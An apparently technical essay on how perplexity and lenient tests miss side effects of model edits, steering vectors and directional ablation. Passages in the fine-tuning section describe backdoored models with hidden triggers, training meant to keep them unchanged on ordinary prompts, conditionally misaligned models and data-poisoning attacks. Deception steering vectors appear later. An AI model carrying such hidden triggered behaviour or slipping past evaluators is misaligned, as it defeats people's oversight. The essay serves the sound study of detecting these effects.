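In most of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". Gupta and colleagues traced the collapses to a mistake in ROME's code. To make edits work across different phrasings, ROME averages the key over several versions of the prompt with random text in front. The code used this averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from the plain prompt in others. This made the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k₀, where k is the averaged key and k₀ is the plain key. If the two keys have little in common, the denominator is close to zero and the update is huge. The first token of a window often has unusual activations, and random text in front moves the subject to a later position, which probably explains why subjects at the start of the prompt were so vulnerable.

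Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tried three new edits on GPT-2 XL with the original code, using the same 50 sentences to measure perplexity:

| Prompt | New answer | Subject | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is located on the continent of | Antarctica | One token, at the start | About 50 times higher |
| The capital of Germany is | Paris | One token, in the middle | Normal |
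| Sri Lanka is located to the south of | Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Nearly unchanged |

In the China edit, the size of the update and the denominator were both about three orders of magnitude outside their usual range. With the corrected code, all the measurements returned to normal.

The alarm is still needed after the correction. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the corrected ROME to make 1,000 consecutive edits to Llama 3 8B. Under realistic test conditions, the edited model answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly and none of the unrelated ones. Gupta and colleagues had better results with 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, but their test was much easier. An edit passed if the new fact was more probable than the old one, and 98% did.

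### Changes that the text never visits

The Sri Lanka edit shows how perplexity can miss a local change. Benz and colleagues do not report what the model wrote after the edit, but the edit very likely worked. In 5,000 single edits to the same model by Gupta and colleagues, the original ROME made the new fact more probable than the old one 99.9% of the time. The edited GPT-2 XL therefore probably places Sri Lanka south of Australia, with almost the same perplexity as before.

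An edit should change one fact and nothing else, so in one sense perplexity should stay the same. But it would probably also have stayed the same if the edit had corrupted everything else the model knew about Sri Lanka, because 50 random sentences are unlikely to mention the country. Averaging can dilute the effect of an altered prediction that appears in the text, but if the altered context never appears, the measured change is zero however large the real one is. Replacing perplexity with KL divergence on the same text doesn't help, because both measures use the same prefixes.

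Another edit from *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* changed the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. Perplexity went from 68.39 to 68.38, but the locality score was 0, meaning that the edited model gave a different answer to an unrelated question. Yang and colleagues present this as a false alarm from the locality test, because the model had not collapsed. That is fair if the test is meant to detect collapse, but it did detect a side effect of the edit that perplexity missed.

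Researchers still use perplexity to show that edits have few side effects. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports a WikiText perplexity of 10.826 after 200 edits and 11.110 after 1,000. These figures are good evidence that the model did not collapse. However, the 800 additional edits, each intended to change the model's output on some subject, raised log-perplexity by only 0.026 nats per token.

Edits can have side effects on unrelated topics. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B and compared its free-form answers with those of the original. One language model proposed differences between the two sets of answers, and another tested each proposal on new answers without being told which model had written them. The edited model often drifted towards politics in Albania,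 Belarus and the USSR. One edit had inserted Tirana, Albania's capital, as an answer. A conventional test that compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on personality questions had shown almost no change. The differences in the free-form answers were modest, though. The testing model's scores had an average AUC of 0.63 to 0.71 in telling the two models' answers apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

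### How rare an unseen context can be

We can calculate how much a clean result rules out. Suppose that a share f of all passages contains an altered context. The chance that N independent passages all miss it is (1 − f)^N. To find the largest f that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^N = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

With 50 test sentences, the altered contexts could occur in up to about 6% of sentences. With 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%. At that last rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day could still receive 300 with such a context every day, even if its prompts resembled the test sentences. A tester would need three million sentences to lower the limit to one in a million.

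The real limit is usually worse. The 281 windows of 1,024 tokens in the WikiText-2 test set would give a limit of about 1% if they were independent, but many come from the same articles. The calculation also assumes that the tester would notice an altered context if one appeared. A tester who looks only at the average might not, so it is better to look at the largest changes on individual tokens too. The limit applies only to text like the test text, and Wikipedia articles are poor evidence of how often a context appears in conversations or code.

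Random text is an inefficient way to look for side effects when we know what the intervention targeted. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests other contexts in which the edited tokens are still the right answer, and also measures KL divergence on random contexts and the likelihood of WikiText-103. The first check covers the contexts where an edit is most likely to cause damage. For the Sri Lanka edit, a tester could ask the model a few dozen questions about Sri Lanka, its neighbours and Australia.

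### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Fine-tuning can create the same problem on a larger scale. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7». The model did so on 94% of prompts with the string and 0% without it. Ordinary text never contains this string, so no amount of held-out text would reveal the behaviour directly.

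The training did have a detectable effect on ordinary text, however. Diff Mining compares two models' scores for every possible next token on 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often. "Whale" ranked first, while no whale-related word ranked high for a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A small rise in the probability of a word that the text seldom contains would hardly change perplexity, but comparing whole distributions can reveal it, even on text without the trigger.

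A developer can also train a modified model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains models to show a hidden behaviour in response to a trigger, and penalises their KL divergence from the original whenever the trigger is missing or wrong. Because this training directly lowers KL on ordinary prompts, a low value there is not evidence that the model is unchanged.

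A trigger can be an ordinary topic rather than a strange string. In another model from Petrowitsch and colleagues, the trigger was any request about classical music, and the model mentioned whales in 79% of its answers to such requests. Wikipedia has many articles about composers, but measuring perplexity on them might still miss this behaviour because they aren't requests to a chatbot. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on data that was 10% insecure code. It gave no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation, but it gave some when the prompt contained a cue related to coding. Someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the cue.

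*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tests for a backdoor by having the poisoned models continue passages from the Pile, a large text collection, with and without the trigger at the end. A successfully poisoned model writes coherently without the trigger and produces gibberish with it.

### When the test supplies the answer

Perplexity on held-out text can miss an edit because the text never mentions the edited fact. Tests of the fact itself can go wrong for a different reason. Many use teacher forcing, which places the correct answer after the question and scores the model on that answer, as in an example from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026).

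Suppose an edit should teach the model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Pretend that the answer has four tokens, "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola", and that the edited model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Prefix supplied by the test | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hor | The question | 0.05 |
| acio | The question + "Hor" | 0.98 |
| Copp | The question + "Horacio" | 0.60 |
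| ola | The question + "Horacio Copp" | 0.99 |

If the model's first choice is a different name, its own answer is wrong from the first token. The test supplies "Hor" anyway, and the remaining tokens are then easy. The model ranks three of the four tokens first and scores 75%. The perplexity of the answer is only 2.42, although the model would produce the whole answer just 3% of the time if we sampled from it. By supplying the correct tokens, the test hides the one mistake that matters. (In ordinary decoding, an early mistake can also lead to further ones.)

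Another common test is even more lenient. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), researchers often count an edit as successful if the new answer has a lower average loss than the old one. An edit can pass this test even if the model prefers some third answer to both.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* shows how much such choices matter. Yang and colleagues tested several editing methods on three models, using questions that the models had originally answered wrongly. Under the usual editing tests, the average success rate was 95.6%. Under conditions closer to real use, it was 38.9%. The two setups differ in four ways, so teacher forcing does not account for the whole gap. Separate experiments on Llama 3 8B, with 3,000 questions, allow us to change one setting at a time:

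| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, teacher forcing, share of tokens correct | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Replace teacher forcing with ordinary decoding | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Let a language model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
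| Let the edited model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

(FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new fact, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory. ROME is the corrected version.)

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points and GRACE's by 37.6. The size of the drop depends on the order of the steps. Without task instructions, the same change lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points and GRACE's by 0.2. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores most when the edit is already fragile, for example because the prompt differs from the one used for editing.

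For every method except GRACE, the last step lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did. In the earlier rows, the test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which also uses information that a user wouldn't have. Edited models that had to stop on their own often continued past the right answer with repetition or false statements. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" correctly and then repeated the name.

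Whether that counts as a failed edit is debatable, since the model did give the new fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most answers in these datasets have fewer than five tokens, while tests with ordinary decoding often allow 512. Some of the last drop may therefore come more from models failing to stop than from models failing to learn the fact. Teacher forcing is harder to defend, because no user supplies the right answer one token at a time. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats ordinary decoding as a core measure of editing success.

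## Steering vectors: the result depends on which text is scored

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs and leaves the weights alone. As a model reads a text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. (A related method removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one.)

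Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the common way to build and use such a vector, called difference of means:

1. Collect texts that show the wanted property, such as joyful answers, and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract: v = mean(with the property) − mean(without it).
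4. When the model runs on a new text, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering strength.

A ROME edit is meant to change predictions on only a few prompts, but a steering vector can change them on any text, so it will usually change perplexity. Whether that change looks like an improvement or damage depends on which text is scored.

### The wedding vector

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector from two prompts, the word "weddings" and a blank. They took the layer 16 activations of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) for "weddings" and subtracted those for the blank. They then added the difference, at strength 1, to the activations at the start of each new text.

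They sampled 300,000 web documents from OpenWebText as test text. Half of these contained at least one of nine words such as "wedding", "married" and "bride". They split the documents into sentences and divided the steered model's perplexity by the original model's. In one version of the experiment, they also tried putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

| Intervention | Perplexity ratio, wedding-related sentences | Perplexity ratio, unrelated sentences |
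|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Steering lowered perplexity by 12.5% on the wedding sentences and hardly changed it on the others. The extra word lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences by almost as much, but raised it by 13% on unrelated sentences.

The gain came from wedding-related words. On average across a sample of 500 documents, steering made "bride" about five times as likely and "wedding" nearly three times as likely. The largest average drop in probability was about 30%, for "Image".

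Still, the wedding half contains these words, so raising their probability lowers its perplexity, even if the model now brings up weddings too readily. Perplexity on the unrelated half barely rises, for the same reason that it barely rises when a model gives some probability to a garbage token that the held-out text never contains. When Turner and colleagues let the model write, more than 90% of continuations mentioned weddings with steering at the most effective layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The ratio of 0.994 is evidence that the model can still predict other people's sentences on other subjects, but only weak evidence that it will stay on those subjects in its own writing.

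### How the mix of topics sets the pooled score

Scoring all the sentences together would give a single figure that depends on how many of them are about weddings. In round numbers, steering changes log-perplexity by −0.13 on wedding sentences and −0.01 on the rest, while the extra word changes it by −0.12 and +0.12. The pooled change is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the tokens:

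| Share of tokens in wedding sentences | Pooled change, steering vector | Pooled change, "weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| 1% | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| 10% | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| 50% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −0.13 | −0.12 |

When 1% of the scored text is about weddings, the vector's intended effect is too small to show after rounding. With an even mix, the extra word seems to do nothing, because it lowers log-perplexity by 0.12 nats on one half and raises it by the same amount on the other. Averaging therefore hides a gain and a loss here, whereas in the pruning examples it diluted a loss.

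Topic matters so much because the change in log-perplexity is KL(p‖q) plus a sum that depends on the source model's errors. In text chosen for its topic, the topic's words are more common than the source model expects, so a vector that favours them makes the sum negative. At low strength, the sum can outweigh the KL term, and perplexity falls. If the source model already predicts the text perfectly, the sum is zero and log-perplexity rises by KL(p‖q).

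Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the latter case for a simplified model that has learned its training text perfectly:

log-perplexity change ≈ (α²/2) · average variance of M

Here M is the amount by which the vector, at strength 1, shifts each token's logit. The variance is over tokens drawn from the source model's predictions. (This is the same half-variance that Felicio used for compressed models.)

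They conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. On a million tokens of general web text, the loss of every model they tested rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. At very large strengths the loss levelled off, because the vector overwhelmed the effect of the prompt and the model made the same predictions for any input. The wedding sentences don't contradict the theorem, since Turner and colleagues selected them by topic and GPT-2-XL had not learned such text perfectly.

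### Deception vectors on WikiText-2

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports perplexity for much stronger steering. Luikham built vectors from honest and deceptive answers by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and added them at every token in layers 19 to 32. Some vectors came from prompts that told the model to deceive, others from scenarios that only gave it a reason to. He recorded the activations either at the last token of the prompt or over the tokens of the answer.

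The unsteered model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 4.81. Each range below covers vectors for two kinds of deception, fabrication and omission, added with a positive sign to encourage that deception or a negative sign to suppress it.

| Source of the vector | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 5.2–5.8 | 7.3–9.1 | 13.4–17.9 |
| Tokens of the answer | 5.5–8.0 | 9.4–64.5 | 35.5–11,146 |
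| Random (six vectors) | 4.9 | 5.1–5.3 | 5.7–6.1 |

Doubling the strength of the prompt-token vectors from 0.5 to 1 multiplied the rise in log-perplexity by 3.5 to 5, close to the factor of 4 expected if the rise is proportional to the square of the strength. Results for the answer-token vectors were far more erratic. At strength 1.5, six of the eight runs had perplexities between 35 and 401, and the other two reached 1,313 and 11,146.

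The model's answers often stayed coherent despite these perplexity figures. GPT-4.1 Mini rated their coherence from 0 to 100. One answer-token vector for suppressing fabrication, at strength 1, raised perplexity tenfold to 48, but the steered model's answers still averaged 100 in scenarios that only tempted it to deceive. On prompts that told it to fabricate, they averaged 90, the same as without steering.

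Perplexity also ranked the two worst runs in the wrong order. They used the same vector with opposite signs. In the tempting scenarios, the run with a perplexity of 11,146 scored 76 for coherence, while the run with a perplexity of 1,313 scored 56. Both would count as collapsed under the perplexity threshold of 1,000 that researchers used to detect ruinous edits.

The judge was lenient with bad text. In a check of 120 answers, those rated below 90 for coherence received an average of 24 from a human and 50 from the judge. But the two mostly agreed on the ranking, and leniency alone seems unlikely to explain perfect scores alongside a tenfold rise in perplexity. Greedy decoding may be part of the explanation, because it always picks the top-ranked token, so the text can stay coherent as long as that token is sensible. The format may also matter, since the vectors came from conversations and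 WikiText consists of encyclopaedia articles.

### What a random vector controls for

Any large change to the activations can damage a model. To find out how much of an effect comes from a vector's direction rather than its length, researchers add a random vector of the same length at the same places. One vector could also seem better than another only because it is longer, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) rescales its vectors to a common length.

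In Luikham's tests, random vectors at strength 1 raised perplexity by 6–11%, compared with 51–90% for the prompt-token vectors, so most of the damage from the prompt-token vectors came from their direction. The random vectors still added 0.06 to 0.10 nats per token, two to four times the increase from quantizing Llama 3 8B to about 4 bits.

The random-vector control also matters for behaviour, because without it one might attribute the whole change to the deception vectors. Luikham steered against fabrication in the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated an answer. The two prompt-token vectors made 97% and 86% of the answers honest, but random vectors made 35% honest on average.

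Equal length does not guarantee an equal effect on predictions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation for small strengths:

KL(p‖q) ≈ (α²/2) · vᵀFv

The matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction, so two vectors of the same length can produce very different divergences. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than an equally long vector built from "Anger" and "Calm". In Llama 3.1 70B, random vectors raised perplexity much less than the deception vectors did. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust each vector's strength until its KL divergence on neutral prompts is about 0.1 nats before comparing the effects on behaviour.

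Even then, random vectors test only a narrow set of alternatives. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Luo and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-14B using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines between their steering vector and the random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.014.

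The steering vector was meant to stop the model from agreeing with users' false claims. At the same KL divergence, random vectors had on average 26.5% of its effect, and vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it had 73%. A steering vector can thus beat every random vector even though many quite different directions would have most of the same effect, so beating random vectors is weak evidence that a vector isolates the concept it is named after.

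One random vector is also too few. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured rate of one category of story event by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Luikham uses six vectors and reports the range, which is better practice.

### Steering a model while it writes

In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) steered five reasoning models at every step while the models worked on competition mathematics problems. They built each vector by comparing activations from attempts that reached the right answer within a token limit with activations from all other attempts. They set the steering strength relative to the length of the activation being changed.

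| Model | Strength | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3% | 62.4% |

The two models that collapsed were also steered most strongly, so the table can't separate the effect of steering strength from the effect of other differences between the models.

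Lu and colleagues found that the vector that ruined the first model's solutions helped it continue attempts that had failed or run too long. They cut these attempts off partway and let the model finish them. Steering raised the share of correct continuations from 26.6% to 66.0%, though this gain is somewhat inflated because they chose the layer and strength using the same test. They also had the steered model predict each next token in solutions written by an unsteered copy, then trained the copy to match those predictions. The copy's score rose from 67.6% to 71.9%.

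So the steered model made useful predictions when the prefix came from an unsteered model, and failed when it had to write the whole solution. Held-out perplexity is also computed on text that the steered model didn't write, so it could miss this kind of failure. We don't know whether it did here, because Lu and colleagues report no perplexity for these runs. We also can't infer perplexity on WikiText from the mathematics scores, whether they collapsed or, as with the Qwen3 models, held steady.

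### Which texts to score

A developer who wants to use perplexity to check a steering vector should score at least three kinds of text and report each separately:

- **Target text**, which shows the property that the vector is meant to change. Perplexity should fall here if the vector encourages the property, and rise if it suppresses it.
- **Unrelated text**, such as Wikipedia articles with the target topic removed. A rise here is a side effect.
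- **Text in the format of actual use.** For a chat model, this means conversations with the usual system prompt and formatting. The vector should act on the same tokens as in use, so if a service steers only the answers, the test should leave the prompts unsteered.

Each score needs the unsteered model and several random vectors beside it. (Scoring text that the steered model has written is a different test.)

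A single sample of conversations may miss side effects that appear only in other kinds of text. For example, a change in how often a model refuses requests is hard to detect with requests that it would never refuse. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) therefore used six sets of prompts, including coding tasks, complaints from angry users and borderline harmful requests. They measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33–50% of the pairs they tested.

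The result can also depend on the language of the text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, using judged fluency and benchmarks instead of perplexity. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often survived, but the answers tended to be less fluent and less relevant. A vector that passes a test on English conversations may still degrade answers more in other languages.

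## Removing one direction: when the first token drives the score

Directional ablation sets the part of a model's activations that lies along a chosen direction to a fixed amount at each token, whereas steering adds a vector to the activations. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, researchers infer that it depended on that direction, and they use perplexity to check that they haven't removed anything else. In one such check on Gemma-2-27B, ablation multiplied perplexity by 15.4 when it changed the activations at the first token of each passage, and by 1.10 when it didn't.

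### An answer that sways the next one

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to the next. The prompt tells the model to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey. It then asks something like "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong inserts Yes or No as the model's own reply. A second question follows, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The coupling between the two questions is the difference that the first answer makes to the second:

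coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes after a first No

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. The test set had 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. In all but one of the models, swapping the first answer changed the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. A first Yes could make a second Yes more or less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made a second Yes less likely for about four in five pairs.

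To find the direction behind this effect, Armstrong recorded the activations at the answer token after a Yes and after a No, subtracted one from the other, averaged the result over many questions and scaled it to length 1. Call this direction g. The ablation then changes each activation vector h as follows:

new h = h − ((h · g) − m) · g

Here h · g measures how far h extends along g, and m is its average on ordinary text. If m is 2 and h · g is 7 for some token, the ablation subtracts 5g from h. Afterwards h · g equals m for every token, so this direction no longer carries the first answer to later tokens. The ablation covers a band of layers, chosen separately for each model.

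Armstrong tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Nineteen were instruction-tuned and three were base models. Ablating g left at most 15% of the coupling in any of the 22 models, while ablating a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models.

### One token in 256

Armstrong checked for side effects in three ways: perplexity on 100 WikiText-2 passages cut off at 256 tokens, accuracy on 200 MMLU questions, and the model's answers to the survey questions when asked alone. For the last check, Armstrong counted how often the model still preferred the same answer, Yes or No, as before the ablation. Armstrong ran all three checks with the ablation at every position, then again with the first token spared. In each cell below, the value before the arrow is for ablation at every position, and the value after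 it is for ablation with the first token spared.

| Model | Perplexity, relative to the original | Coupling left | MMLU change (points) | Standalone answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.40 → 1.101 | 0.00 → 0.00 | −23.2 → −1.7 | 83% → 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.146 → 1.003 | 0.06 → 0.07 | −0.8 → +1.3 | 30% → 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.858 → 1.003 | 0.07 → 0.13 | −1.3 → +0.7 | 72% → 60% |
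| Qwen3-4B | 1.438 → 1.013 | 0.03 → 0.05 | −1.5 → +1.3 | 66% → 66% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 1.010 → 1.002 | 0.02 → 0.02 | +0.2 → +0.5 | 94% → 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.024 → 1.001 | 0.12 → 0.12 | −3.3 → −1.5 | 96% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.049 → 1.004 | 0.09 → 0.10 | −1.5 → −0.8 | 95% → 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.806 → 1.002 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.3 → −0.3 | 93% → 95% |

For Gemma-2-27B, the rise in log-perplexity fell from 2.73 nats per token to 0.10, and the coupling stayed at zero. Changing the first token must have damaged the predictions at many later positions. If it had damaged only the prediction made at the first token, the log-probability of that prediction would have had to drop by about 670 nats, a factor of roughly 10^292 in probability, to account for the 2.64-nat difference in the average over a 256-token passage.

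Leaving the first token unedited should not bring the coupling back, because that token comes before the first answer. A language model's activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position, so the first token's activations can't contain information about whether the answer was Yes or No and didn't need to be edited.

Without this comparison, one might conclude that Gemma's general ability to predict text depends on g. Armstrong also tried weaker ablations and narrower bands of layers, still ablating at every position. Even the least disruptive settings that removed most of the coupling multiplied Gemma's perplexity by 3.9 and raised perplexity by 61% in Qwen3-1.7B and 55% in Qwen3-32B.

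Gemma also lost 23.2 points on MMLU, so the high perplexity was more than a scoring artefact. That loss shrank to 1.7 points (three or four questions out of 200) when the ablation skipped the first token. Perplexity correctly reflected serious damage but couldn't show that it came from ablating the first token, which was avoidable.

The result for Qwen3-32B is harder to interpret. Its perplexity rose by 81%, yet it lost only 0.3 points on MMLU and kept 93% of its standalone answers. The measures may disagree because the MMLU and survey prompts always open with the same chat formatting, while a WikiText passage can open with almost any word. Or the model may have lost some ability that neither test measures.

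### Why later predictions depend on the first token

In each layer, an attention head lets a token gather information from itself and the tokens before it. The head scores each of these tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. These weights must add up to 1, even when none of the earlier tokens is useful. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that in that case many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. They named these tokens attention sinks.

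They discovered this while trying to run models on very long texts with limited memory. A program can save memory by keeping only the stored activations of the most recent tokens, but doing so eventually discards the first ones. The table shows what happened to Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
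| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed something at the start but hardly cared what it was. (Ordinary windowed scoring doesn't cause this collapse, because the program recomputes each window from scratch and whichever token comes first can serve as the sink.)

An invented example shows why losing the sink is so harmful. Suppose a head scores the first token at 5 and ten other tokens at 0. Softmax gives the first token 94% of the weight and the other ten a total of 6%, so the head adds little information from them. If an edit lowers the first token's score to 0, the other ten receive 91%. The head then adds about fourteen times as much information from them at every position where it would otherwise have done almost nothing.

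The first token is also easy to damage consistently. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to it, while it can't attend to any other token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, after a certain layer, the first token's activations point in almost the same direction for every input. An edit that harms the sink in one passage is therefore likely to harm it in all of them. The opposite happens with pruned facts, where few tokens are affected and averaging dilutes the damage.

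A few of the sink's activations are also enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found two of them at the first token of Llama 2 13B and changed only those two, at one layer. Setting both to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting each to its average left perplexity at 4.88.

Armstrong's ablation also replaces a value with an average, but its average, m, is taken over ordinary tokens and excludes the first token. In Gemma-2-27B, applying the ablation to the first token moves that token along g by about 27 times the standard deviation of ordinary tokens. If every passage opened with the same special token, the average value at the first token would equal its actual value, so replacing the value with that average would change nothing.

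How far the first token moves doesn't explain why perplexity rises more in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-14B, the first token moved by about 300 standard deviations, but perplexity rose by only 8%. Across the 19 instruction-tuned models, the size of the move didn't correlate with the rise in perplexity (0.01). A better predictor was how closely g aligned with the direction in which activations on ordinary text vary most (0.73). The first token accounts for most of the rise, but we don't yet fully understand why the rise is so large in some models.

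### Which test settings matter

Armstrong compared ablations that did and didn't touch the first token, but kept the passage length fixed. Armstrong also doesn't state whether each passage began with a start-of-text token, which other studies suggest can matter a great deal.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, scored unmodified models on WikiText with and without the marker. They also set the massive activations to zero with the marker in place:

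| Model | With the marker | Without it | With it, massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 5.12 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 5.00 | 26 million |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 4.87 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 57.14 | 101.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.60 | 7.09 |

Llama 2 and Mistral can use any first token as a sink but collapse without the massive activations. Gemma 2 9B needs the marker as its sink, but zeroing its massive activations raises perplexity by only 11%. The difference probably comes from training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) finds that a model whose training text always began with the marker loses its sink when the marker is missing, while a model trained without the marker forms a sink at whatever token comes first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that developers have no consistent practice for including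 the marker in training text.

A tester who left out the marker could therefore compare an ablated Gemma model with an original that was already broken. Armstrong reports only perplexity ratios, so readers can't check the original Gemma-2-27B's score to rule this out. The large loss on MMLU makes it unlikely that a missing marker caused the whole effect, but the ratio of 15.4 might depend on whether the marker was included.

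The result also depends on which tokens the ablation skips. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the sixteenth position and found sinks both there and at the first position. If a program joins several documents, each with its own marker, skipping only the first token of the window may not be enough.

Sparing only tokens with unusually large activations is also unsafe. Armstrong tried this with a threshold of ten times the median size, and Gemma's perplexity was still 2.6 times the original. A likely reason is that Gemma's first token is only about ten times the typical size, so it sometimes falls below the threshold. The spared tokens made up 0.36% of the text, less than one in 256. This can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity still rose 21% under the same rule, and its first token is about 43 times the typical size.

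The effect of passage length is untested. If a damaged sink adds the same loss at every later position, it will raise perplexity by the same factor with 256-token and 2,048-token windows. If the damage fades with distance, short passages will make it look worse. As an extreme example, if an ablation added 2.6 nats to each of the first 256 tokens and nothing after that, perplexity would rise 13-fold with 256-token windows but only 38% with 2,048-token windows. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that its measure of sink strength tends to fall as the input gets longer, so some fading is plausible.

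Overlapping the windows wouldn't solve the problem, because every window still has a first token, and an ablation at every position still changes that token's representation. The scored tokens attend to this damaged attention sink even if it is hundreds of tokens away.

Armstrong also reports how much coupling remains after ablating a random direction, but not how that ablation affects perplexity. We therefore can't tell whether Gemma's collapse is specific to g or whether ablating many other directions at the first token would also cause it.

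All of this applies to models with ordinary softmax attention. Some newer designs have a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Others give each head a separate parameter to absorb unwanted attention. The first token is still worth checking in these models, because it can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter (*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, 2026).

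### A low perplexity cost and changed answers

Leaving the direction in place at the first token reduced the rise in perplexity to 1.3% or less in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. Some of these models' answers still changed a lot. Qwen3-4B's perplexity rose by 1.3% and its MMLU score went up slightly, but a third of its standalone answers switched between Yes and No. The log-odds of its answers moved by 10.8 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 49,000.

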